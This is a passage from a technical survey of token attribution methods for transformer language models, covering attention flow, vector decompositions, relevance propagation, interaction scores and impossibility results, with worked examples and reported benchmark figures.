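where $|f|$ is the total flow and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a pipe gets close to empty or full, which pushes the solution away from extreme splits. The function is strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximum, and with a small enough $\mu$ the total flow is as close to the true maximum as one likes.

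They also offer three choices of capacity, each averaged over the heads:

- **Attention:** the attention weights themselves.
- **Gradient:** how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each attention weight, with negative values set to zero.
- **Product:** the attention weight times its gradient, again with negative values set to zero.

The gradients address one weakness of ordinary flow, which gives the same scores whatever output we ask about.

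Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then claim that the resulting scores are Shapley values. But their proof uses the same payoff as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's, the sum of the outflows in one fixed flow, and repeats the statement that blocking one token does not affect the outflow of the others. They do not discuss Metzger and colleagues' example, and the objection still applies. The barrier determines which maximum flow to use, but the tokens still share limited capacity, so blocking one and recomputing the flow can change the outflow of the others.

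In the narrow-pipe example, the barrier gives each token 0.25, which happens to be the right answer for the recomputed game because the tokens are interchangeable. For "key" and "cabinets", a barrier with a very small $\mu$ gives about 0.49 and 0.51, while recomputing the flow for every set gives 0.45 and 0.55.

The method could still be useful without the theorem. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested it on BERT classifiers for five data sets. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted label. A larger drop is better:

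| Data set | Attention | Gradient | Product | Rollout | Best method by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.260 | 0.443 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.434 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.249 | 0.396 |

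The product version came first on every data set except Yelp. Its lead was large on IMDB but tiny on Amazon and AG News. Masking the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little damage, gave similar results, and the product version again led on all but Yelp.

The product version did less well when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured the classifier's F1 score after masking the top tokens, where lower is better. It was not the best on any of the five data sets. On AG News, for example, it scored 0.64 and a gradient-based method scored 0.58.

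The supposed Shapley guarantee can't explain the good results, because it applies equally to all three versions, and the attention version did worse on IMDB than all 15 other methods in the comparison. The gradients probably make the difference. The flow network includes flow to every position in the top layer, but a BERT classifier reads only the hidden state at one special token. Using gradients gives the edges to the unused positions zero capacity, because the top-layer attention weights there don't affect the output.

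Attention flow also saves little time over removal. On a ten-word sentence, it took 2.3 seconds, about the same as Kernel SHAP, while rollout took 0.15 seconds. The amount of computation flow requires is still a concern, and *FlowPrune* prunes the network to try to reduce it.

In a follow-up, *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) kept the three kinds of weights but replaced maximum flow with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. They write that the field has not yet established which graph algorithm works best. They report better results than most existing methods, but they do not include Generalized Attention Flow as a baseline, so it is unclear whether PageRank improves on flow.

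### A game about attention

If someone computed true Shapley values for attention flow, recomputing the flow for every set of tokens, the four conditions would hold for the division of the flow but not for the division of the model's output. The output is the payoff of a different game.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this, writing that the total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. But the total flow into a single final hidden state is always exactly 1, as the argument about rollout showed, so it doesn't reflect confidence either.

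The null player condition shows how little carries over. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer but none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. But in the example with the narrow pipe, token 2 can have zero flow simply because the algorithm sent everything through token 1. The converse fails too. In the earlier case where $W_V W_O$ is zero in every head, "key" is a null player for the output but still gets a positive share of the flow.

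An example from Metzger and colleagues shows the gap in a trained model. A sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji at the end lowered that probability to 10% and raised the probability of a positive label from 1% to 59%. Attention flow ranked "killer" as the most important word in both versions and gave the emoji a low score. By their theorem, those scores are Shapley values, but they don't reflect that the emoji reversed the label. When the researchers computed flow for each head separately, they found heads whose flow to the emoji was 1.0, which averaging the heads had hidden.

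Eggen and colleagues call a game of this kind a proxy game. Its Shapley values are informative about the model only to the extent that the proxy behaves like it. They tested several proxy games on BERT classifiers. Shapley values computed from the model's actual output did consistently well, while games built from attention weights alone did notably worse. The best proxy multiplied attention by gradients and used only the special token from which BERT makes its prediction. It performed about as well as SHAP, but finding it required experiments on the model's output.

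*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information routing, which attention describes, from output attribution, which Shapley values of the prediction provide. Maximum flow may not measure routing well either. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that it scores a path by the smallest capacity along it, and so measures how much could pass along the path rather than how much arrives. Gradients could supply the signs that attention weights lack, but capacities can't be negative, so Generalized Attention Flow discards the evidence that a token worked against the prediction.

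In "the key to the cabinets", "cabinets" had a negative Shapley value for the probability of a singular verb, but it has a higher Shapley value than "key" for the recomputed attention flow. Both sets of scores satisfy all four conditions. The numbers are invented, but a real model could produce both sets at once. An investigator who looked only at the flow would conclude that "cabinets" did more than "key" to produce the singular verb, when it made that verb less likely.

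## Can a hidden state be split into parts owed to each token?

Attention rollout and attention flow leave out the value vectors, so they track how strongly one position attends to another but not what it receives. A more thorough kind of tracing follows the vectors themselves. Layers mostly add vectors together, so one can try to write each hidden state as a sum with one vector per input token:

$$x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^l + b_i^l$$

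Here $x_{i \leftarrow k}^l$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. The last term is the part from the model's biases, which are learned constants that belong to no token. If the split holds through the last layer, the output matrix turns each part into a contribution to the logit, and this contribution can be negative.

### From attention weights to vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) took the first step within a single attention layer. Attention adds up terms of the form $a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, so the paper's norm-based analysis scores position $j$ by the length of its term instead of by the weight $a_{ij}$ alone. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, gets very large attention weights, but its transformed vector tends to be short where the weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69),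 so it adds little. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity correlates strongly with the length of its vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and layer normalisation. The residual connection is easy, because the old hidden state simply joins the position's own term. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and rescales each entry by a learned factor $\gamma$. To split it, they subtract each part's own mean but divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector $y$:

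$$y_k \;\mapsto\; \frac{y_k - \text{mean}(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The results add up to the true output, apart from a bias.

They then measured how much of each attention block's output comes from other positions. For BERT, the estimate is 97.1% from the attention weights alone and 48.6% under rollout's assumption that half of each hidden state stays at its own position. It falls to 18.8% when the vectors, the residual connection and the normalisation are all included. Rollout therefore moves far too much credit between positions in every layer. The low figure also helps explain why Brunner and colleagues could recover most of BERT's tokens from its last layer.

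### Combining the layers

In BERT, a second residual connection and a second normalisation follow the feed-forward network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, included both but dropped the feed-forward network's own output, because a nonlinear function doesn't split into a sum. They took the length of each part and combined the layers by rollout. To see what each component adds, they compared the scores with a gradient-based ranking of the tokens in film reviews:

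| What the score includes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, with rollout's fixed half | −0.24 |
| Lengths of the value vectors | 0.44 |
| The same, plus the first residual connection | 0.73 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| The same, plus the second residual connection and normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Covering more of the layer doesn't always improve the scores. Adding the first normalisation without the second made them useless. The score that earlier made BERT appear unable to use the decisive word in a grammar problem also stopped after the first normalisation, so omitting the second may have distorted it as much as omitting the feed-forward network. However, the scores here were compared with those of another attribution method, so a high correlation shows that the two methods agree, not necessarily that the scores are faithful.

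Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using lengths, because a long vector may point away from the sum. Their method, ALTI, scores a part by how close it lies to the block's output. Suppose that three tokens contribute the parts (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (0, 2). By length, the first two tokens matter most, although they cancel. ALTI gives all the credit to the third. That describes the sum well, but removing either of the first two tokens would move the output by 3, more than removing the third would. ALTI did better than gradient-based methods on deletion tests with three BERT-like models. (Such tests have weaknesses of their own.)

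Both methods turn every vector into a non-negative number before rollout combines the layers, so the result cannot show whether two parts cancel in a later layer or whether a part lowers the logit.

### Keeping the vectors to the end

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, carry the vectors themselves through the whole network. At the embeddings, each position has one part, its own token. Attention then builds the new parts from the old ones, using the weights the model computed:

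$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

For the feed-forward network, they replace the activation function $g$ with a line through the origin with slope $g(z)/z$, where $z$ is the function's input. The line gives exactly $g(z)$ at $z$, and because it passes through the origin, they can apply it to each token's share of $z$ separately. They also divide the biases among the tokens, giving more to parts that are long and point along the bias. Finally, they pass the parts through the classifier on top of the model, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each label.

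Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, do the same for decoders, but use the tangent to $g$ at $z$ as the line. The tangent usually doesn't pass through the origin, so they include its intercept in the bias term with the model's other constants. They say the decomposition is exact for virtually all current transformers.

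Both decompositions reproduce the hidden state exactly, yet they can divide it differently. Take an activation function that squares positive inputs, and let token A supply 2 and token B supply 1, so the output is $3^2 = 9$:

| Rule | A | B | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (slope 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Tangent (slope 6) | 12 | 6 | −9 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 5 | – | 13 |

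With ReLU, a common function that sets negative inputs to zero, the two lines coincide, but the split can still mislead. If A contributes 5 and B contributes −6, the output and the slope are both 0, so neither token gets any credit, even though removing B would raise the output to 5.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Residual connections | Layer normalisation | Feed-forward network | Combining layers |
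|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, 2020 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | One layer only |
| Norm-based, 2021 | First | First, observed deviation | Omitted | One layer only |
| GlobEnc | Both | Both, observed deviation | Omitted | Lengths, then rollout |
| ALTI | First | First, observed deviation | Omitted | Closeness to output, then rollout |
| DecompX | Both | Both, observed deviation | Line through the origin | Vectors |
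| Oh and Schuler | Both | Both, observed deviation | Tangent | Vectors |

Keeping the vectors worked better on BERT classifiers. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in film reviews, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc. With only DecompX's top 10% of tokens left, the classifier's accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. They also removed components of DecompX in turn, and leaving out the classifier on top worsened the results most, more than leaving out the feed-forward networks. Without the classifier, each token's score is the same for every label, as it is with rollout.

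Oh and Schuler used their decomposition to study which context words language models rely on. They subtract a token's part from the logits, reapply the softmax, and record the change in the log probability of the next word, without running the model again. In a small decoder, OPT with 125 million parameters, the most important context words were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word. Words linked to it by grammar or by reference to the same person or thing came second. But the subtraction leaves the attention weights as they were with the token present, so it underestimates words that matter mainly by directing attention to other words. Grammatical words could well be among them.

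### Relevance propagation

One can also compute a split backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, starts with the logit and divides it among the numbers in the last layer, then divides each share among the numbers below, and so on down to the embeddings. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state the conservation rule behind it. If $R_t^l$ is the relevance at position $t$ after layer $l$, then, leaving biases aside,

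$$\sum_t R_t^l = \text{logit} \quad \text{for every } l \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } L$$

In a linear step, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. An activation function passes its relevance unchanged to its input.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to transformers, but only to rank attention heads, so it did not trace relevance back to the input. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues combined relevance with gradients to weight the attention matrices, then chained the layers by rollout. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) also uses rollout but favours heads it identifies as important. Arras and colleagues left the 2021 method out of their comparison because it does not conserve relevance inside the attention layers and can be numerically unstable.

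*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient methods are unreliable on transformers. It proposes treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants, so that all relevance passes through the value vectors.

Applied to the whole network, relevance propagation gives the same split as DecompX, except for the biases. It passes relevance unchanged through an activation function and then divides it in proportion to the inputs. This multiplies each token's share by $g(z)/z$, the same slope DecompX uses. To compute the split, DecompX carries a vector for every token at every position, while relevance propagation needs one backward pass for each output it explains.

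### What frozen attention leaves out

All of these decompositions treat the attention weights as constants, although the weights depend on the tokens too. Suppose a prompt offers two items, B and C, and a word A tells the model which one to read. The final position has already taken in A in an earlier layer, and A now affects its query. A has no useful value vector. B's value is 0 and C's is 1. With A present, C gets a weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1. Without A, the weights are the other way round:

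$$\text{with A: } 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad \text{without A: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

Splitting the output with attention frozen assigns 0.9 to C and 0 to A. These parts sum exactly to the output, yet removing A lowers the output by 0.8. An exact split therefore accounts for the whole output, but a token's part need not equal the effect of removing that token.

Value Zeroing, the experiment from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it would miss A's effect here too. Layer normalisation causes a milder form of this problem. A token with a large part raises the standard deviation, which shrinks every other token's part, but the frozen split does not credit the token for this shrinkage.

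Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, freeze nothing. The method picks a baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a row of mask tokens, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real embeddings, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k^0 - \bar{x}_k) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_k^0} f\big(\bar{x} + t\,(x^0 - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

The scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. In the example, let A's effect on the attention scores and C's value grow together from nothing to full strength. At stage $t$, the output is $t\,w(t)$, where C's weight $w$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and averages 0.5 by symmetry. C's credit is that average, and A gets the remaining 0.4:

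| Method | A | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value, with B in place | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Integrated gradients match Shapley values in this example, but not in general. The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, and the points along the line are blends of embeddings that correspond to no word. The method has often done poorly on transformers. In the film-review test above, it scored 0.340, far below DecompX, though Modarressi and colleagues used only ten steps and took the length of each token's vector, which discards the sign.

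The frozen-attention problem also matters for people who shorten prompts to save money. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) deletes the tokens with the lowest GlobEnc or DecompX scores. It bounds the damage by assuming that the harm from deleting a token is at most a constant times the token's score. In the example, A's score is 0 but deleting it does harm of 0.8, so no constant satisfies the assumption. The scores also come from a BERT model, not from the language model that reads the shortened prompt.

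Their results suggest that the assumption is safer for some tasks than for others. When they kept 80% of the tokens, Llama-3 8B's classification accuracy fell only from 0.949 to 0.942 with GlobEnc and 0.936 with DecompX. On mathematical reasoning, its success rate fell from 0.786 to 0.500 with GlobEnc and 0.652 with DecompX. Raiyan and colleagues attribute such losses to dependencies between tokens, which their bound covers with a separate term.

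### Giving credit for directing attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended relevance propagation to the attention weights. When two numbers are multiplied, as an attention weight and a value are, each gets half of the relevance. The half that goes to the weights then has to pass back through the softmax. If $z_i$ is the score that the softmax turned into the weight $a_i$, and $R_{a_i}$ is the relevance of that weight, the rule is

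$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_m R_{a_m} \Big)$$

Whatever reaches the scores is again split in half, between the query and the key.

In the example with A, B and C, the rule splits the output of 0.9 equally between C's value and C's weight, giving 0.45 to each. Scores of 2.2 for C and 0 for B produce the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the relevance that gets through the softmax is 2.2 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.45), or about 0.10. Half of that, about 0.05, goes to the query, through which A acts. This is more than zero, but small for a token whose removal lowers the output by 0.8. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the observed scores, and near a weight of 0.9 that slope is too shallow to reflect the effect of a change as large as removing A.

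Most of the 0.45 has also disappeared, so the rule breaks conservation. Arras and colleagues consider this justifiable, because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, and one can regard the missing relevance as belonging to a bias. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers ignore the positional encoding, so they also lose whatever relevance belongs to a token's position rather than its identity.

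Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful explanations than other methods gave on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. But You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that crediting the attention weights can make things worse. On BERT classifiers, they correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores:

| Method | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
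|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The softmax rule probably estimates a token's effect on attention so badly that ignoring the effect is better, at least in BERT. Otherwise, a method that tries to credit this effect should come closer to leave-one-out scores, which include it. Switching the rule off helped most in the middle and later layers. When You and colleagues masked many tokens in order of their scores, instead of one at a time, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short sentences (0.83 against 0.79) and behind on the full reviews (6.36 against 6.75).

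They also showed that the half-and-half rule gives different relevances depending on how a calculation is grouped. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. Computed as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. Computed as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. You and colleagues then built two attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79.

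*Layer-wise Target Propagation* makes the division an explicit setting. The method sends the direction that raises the chosen token's logit backwards through the network and splits each attention head into value, query and key paths, with weights that sum to 1. It does the same for the feed-forward network of current models, which multiplies one set of numbers by another that acts as a gate. By default, half the weight goes to the content being moved and half to the queries, keys and gates that control the movement.

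The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favour giving the control paths some of the credit. On factual prompts, token scores were best when 50% to 70% of the weight went to content, and worse when content got everything. *DePass*, which freezes the attention weights, scored lower on all three tasks in the masking test described earlier, where higher is better:

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
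|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Last position's attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

On reading comprehension, averaging the attention weights of the last position did nearly as well, so the more complex method helps much more on some tasks than on others. The backward pass is also much faster than carrying every token's part forward. It took 129 seconds on the reading-comprehension task, compared with 5,452 for DePass.

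The method gives up some exactness: it uses a softmax rule like AttnLRP's and loses about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. At the input, the normalised gap between the sum of the scores and the logit is 0.73, compared with 1.01 for multiplying each embedding by its gradient. If the gap is relative to the size of the logit, as the name suggests, scoring every token zero would give a gap of 1. The scores may still rank the tokens well, but they are not shares of the logit.

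Attribution graphs face the same problem. They trace a prediction back through features, directions in the hidden states that tend to stand for one recognisable thing. In the graphs that Anthropic's researchers published in early 2025, attention patterns stay fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. In a follow-up later that year, Anthropic's researchers split the attention score itself. The score is a dot product, so if the query and the key are each sums of parts, it is exactly a sum over pairs:

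$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b q_a \cdot k_b$$

In the example, one term would pair A's part of the query with C's key and show why C got the attention. This split is exact only before the softmax. Each term also belongs to a pair of tokens, so scoring A alone requires another rule for dividing the credit.

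## When can one score per token be trusted?

Some of the credit for an output may belong to two tokens together and to neither alone. A list with one score per token cannot represent that credit, whether the scores come from removing tokens or from tracing them through the layers. Suppose an output is either 0 or 1 and depends on two tokens. The model may need both tokens to output 1, as when an answer combines two facts, or either token may be enough, as when a prompt states the same fact twice.

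| | Model needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither token | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one token | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out score of each token | 1 | 0 |

When the model needs both tokens, whichever is added second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders splits the credit equally. The credit is also split equally when either token is enough. Someone repairing a prompt would want to tell these cases apart, because deleting one token destroys the output when the model needs both and changes nothing when either is enough, but the equal scores don't distinguish them.

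Leave-one-out scores separate the two cases, but they give zero both to each mention of a fact stated twice and to a token that has no effect. Reporting both lists would be enough for two tokens, but in a long prompt it still wouldn't show which tokens depend on which.

### Scores for groups of tokens

An interaction score measures what a pair does beyond the sum of its members' separate effects:

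$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction score for two tokens is 1 when the model needs both and −1 when either is enough. For "key" and "cabinets" in the first worked example, it is the extra 0.15 that the Shapley value split between them. A positive score means that the tokens work together, and a negative one usually means that they are redundant. Larger groups have interaction scores too, but there are too many groups to test one by one. A prompt of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words.

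*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made the search practical for inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences. In its running example, a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds that "never" and "fails" together make the review positive, whereas single-word scores credit each word separately.

SPEX rewrites the value function as a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every group $T$:

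$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Each group's coefficient is added if an even number of the group's tokens are present and subtracted otherwise. In the two-token example, each single token has a coefficient of −1/4 whether the model needs both tokens or either one is enough. The pair's coefficient is +1/4 in the first case and −1/4 in the second, so the sum distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values.

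SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It masks words in batches designed to split the coefficients into many separate sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting all the masks in a batch by a fixed pattern either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. SPEX identifies the group from the sign changes over a series of shifts, using an error-correcting code like those used for noisy channels. The method can fail if many interactions matter at once.

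Kang and colleagues masked random words or sentences in film reviews and two question-answering data sets, then checked how well each method predicted the output. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each input one score. They also tested a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that those two occurrences interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. This interaction is a more useful clue to the error than a low score for "trolley", though it comes from a single puzzle.

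The main obstacle is computation, since SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were themselves among the most important. Decision trees capture such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the language model's outputs on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

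Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the best linear formula, which has one weight per input. The linear formula stopped improving as they added runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. The linear formula's remaining error therefore comes largely from interactions, and more data would not remove it. SHAP did much worse than the linear formula and sometimes predicted masked outputs worse than a constant would. Shapley values divide the credit for one output and aren't fitted to predict others, so SHAP's poor predictions don't mean that its Shapley values were wrong.

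These tests use uniformly random masks, which hide about half of the words. The results therefore describe the model's behaviour on badly damaged text, and an interaction that matters there may not matter near the full prompt. Agreement with human labels can confirm which sentences matter, but not that the model needs them together. In one 128-sentence example, SPEX's top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked only a set of sentences, without indicating how they combine.

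### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Another way to deal with interactions is to make the players larger. "Never fails" is no longer a problem if the whole sentence gets one score. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a text that the user has supplied, such as a news article, by how much they led the model to write a particular statement. ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences, records the probability $p$ of the original statement, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a linear formula to the log odds:

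$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fit includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Because of this sparsity, 32 runs were enough for one context of 98 sentences, fewer than leave-one-out needs.

Deleting a sentence also does less damage than deleting a word, since the remaining text is usually grammatical. But scoring whole sentences loses detail. If a lease says "Pets are not allowed", the sentence gets the credit for the model's answer, and the score can't show that the answer depended on "not".

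Interactions between sentences remain, and ContextCite's formula has no term for them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured how well ContextCite's scores predict the effects of random deletions. On Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.97 for questions about a single Wikipedia article and 0.94 for news summaries, but 0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. HotpotQA also had the lowest correlation on the two other models tested. A lower correlation would be expected if some answers need two sentences at once, though the data sets also differ in other ways. Still, 0.87 is high, so an additive score for each sentence is often a good approximation.

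Word scores also carry over from one model to another less well than sentence scores do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted parts of a text and compared the resulting scores across models. The median agreement between two models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The gap was just as large between open models with deterministic outputs, so randomness in the responses doesn't explain it. Each model's word scores may still be right for that model, but someone who can't run the model being studied has less reason to trust word scores from a substitute.

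### What a score can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often read a positive score as a sign that more of a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for a large class of methods. The class has two defining conditions:

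- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. This is the efficiency condition for Shapley values.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The theorem states that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with exactly that behaviour for which the feature receives exactly that score.

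A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness requires the score to be 1. Because the score depends only on the two end points, it is the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the input. For several features, the proof uses models that depend on just one of them, and linearity reduces these to the same case.

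Therefore, no rule for reading the scores beats guessing in the worst case. If a rule detects a behaviour in 80% of the cases where it is present, it also reports the behaviour at least 80% of the time for some models that lack it.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks generally meet the last condition. Because the worst case might never arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used the scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients did much better on some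 tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover tokens, because they don't vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The conclusion holds for deletion-based scores even without the theorem, because the model's response to "keys" in place of "key" never enters the calculation and so the score can't show it. Even the effect of deleting a token, which does enter the calculation, can't be determined from a Shapley value, as the two-token example showed.

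The theorem doesn't rule out answering direct questions about how a change to the input affects the output. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and one can always change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. A question about a prompt is usually much narrower, such as whether "keys" would change the verb, which takes one run to answer.

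*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, on rankings across retrained models. Suppose two features are nearly copies of each other. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from run to run, unless it leaves the two features unordered. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. This matters for claims about what the data show, but less for someone investigating one particular model, who wants the ranking to follow that model.

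### Can a transformer add up its words?

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection specific to transformers. An additive model gives every word a weight and sums the weights, so a review with "perfect" three times should score higher than one with "perfect" once. Attention instead averages value vectors, and the average of three identical vectors is the same vector. Without position information, every layer therefore produces the same hidden state for one "perfect" as for three. Leemann and colleagues conclude that a transformer can't represent an additive model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output.

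The proof leaves out position vectors, which let a real model tell the two reviews apart. A special token at the start of every input also makes this possible, because its share of the average shrinks as the input gets longer. Leemann and colleagues reply that recovering the sum from the average would be too hard for a network of reasonable size to learn. They trained BERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule, and the models' outputs barely changed with the number of times "perfect" was repeated. This supports their view, although texts made of one repeated word would almost never have appeared in the training data.

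Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The output, in log odds, is an average of the values weighted by importance:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\, v(t_i)}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 3 and a weight $e^s$ of 9, while "the" has a value of 1 and a weight of 1. Alone, "the" gives an output of 1. Next to "perfect", it gets only a tenth of the weight, and the output is (27 + 1)/10 = 2.8. A single score for "the" would have to describe both cases.

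Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from reviews and used each method's scores to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next-best method's, AttnLRP. They had fitted this version of SLALOM to the same kind of removals, which gave it an advantage. When they tested only how the scores ranked the words, SLALOM did as well as SHAP.

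SLALOM averages token values, so two tokens that are each negative alone can never be positive together. It therefore can't describe a model that gives a positive output only when both tokens are present. It also ignores word order. The success of ContextCite's linear formula suggests that additive scores can work well around one particular prompt, at least for sentences, even if no transformer is additive over all possible texts.

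### How researchers test the scores

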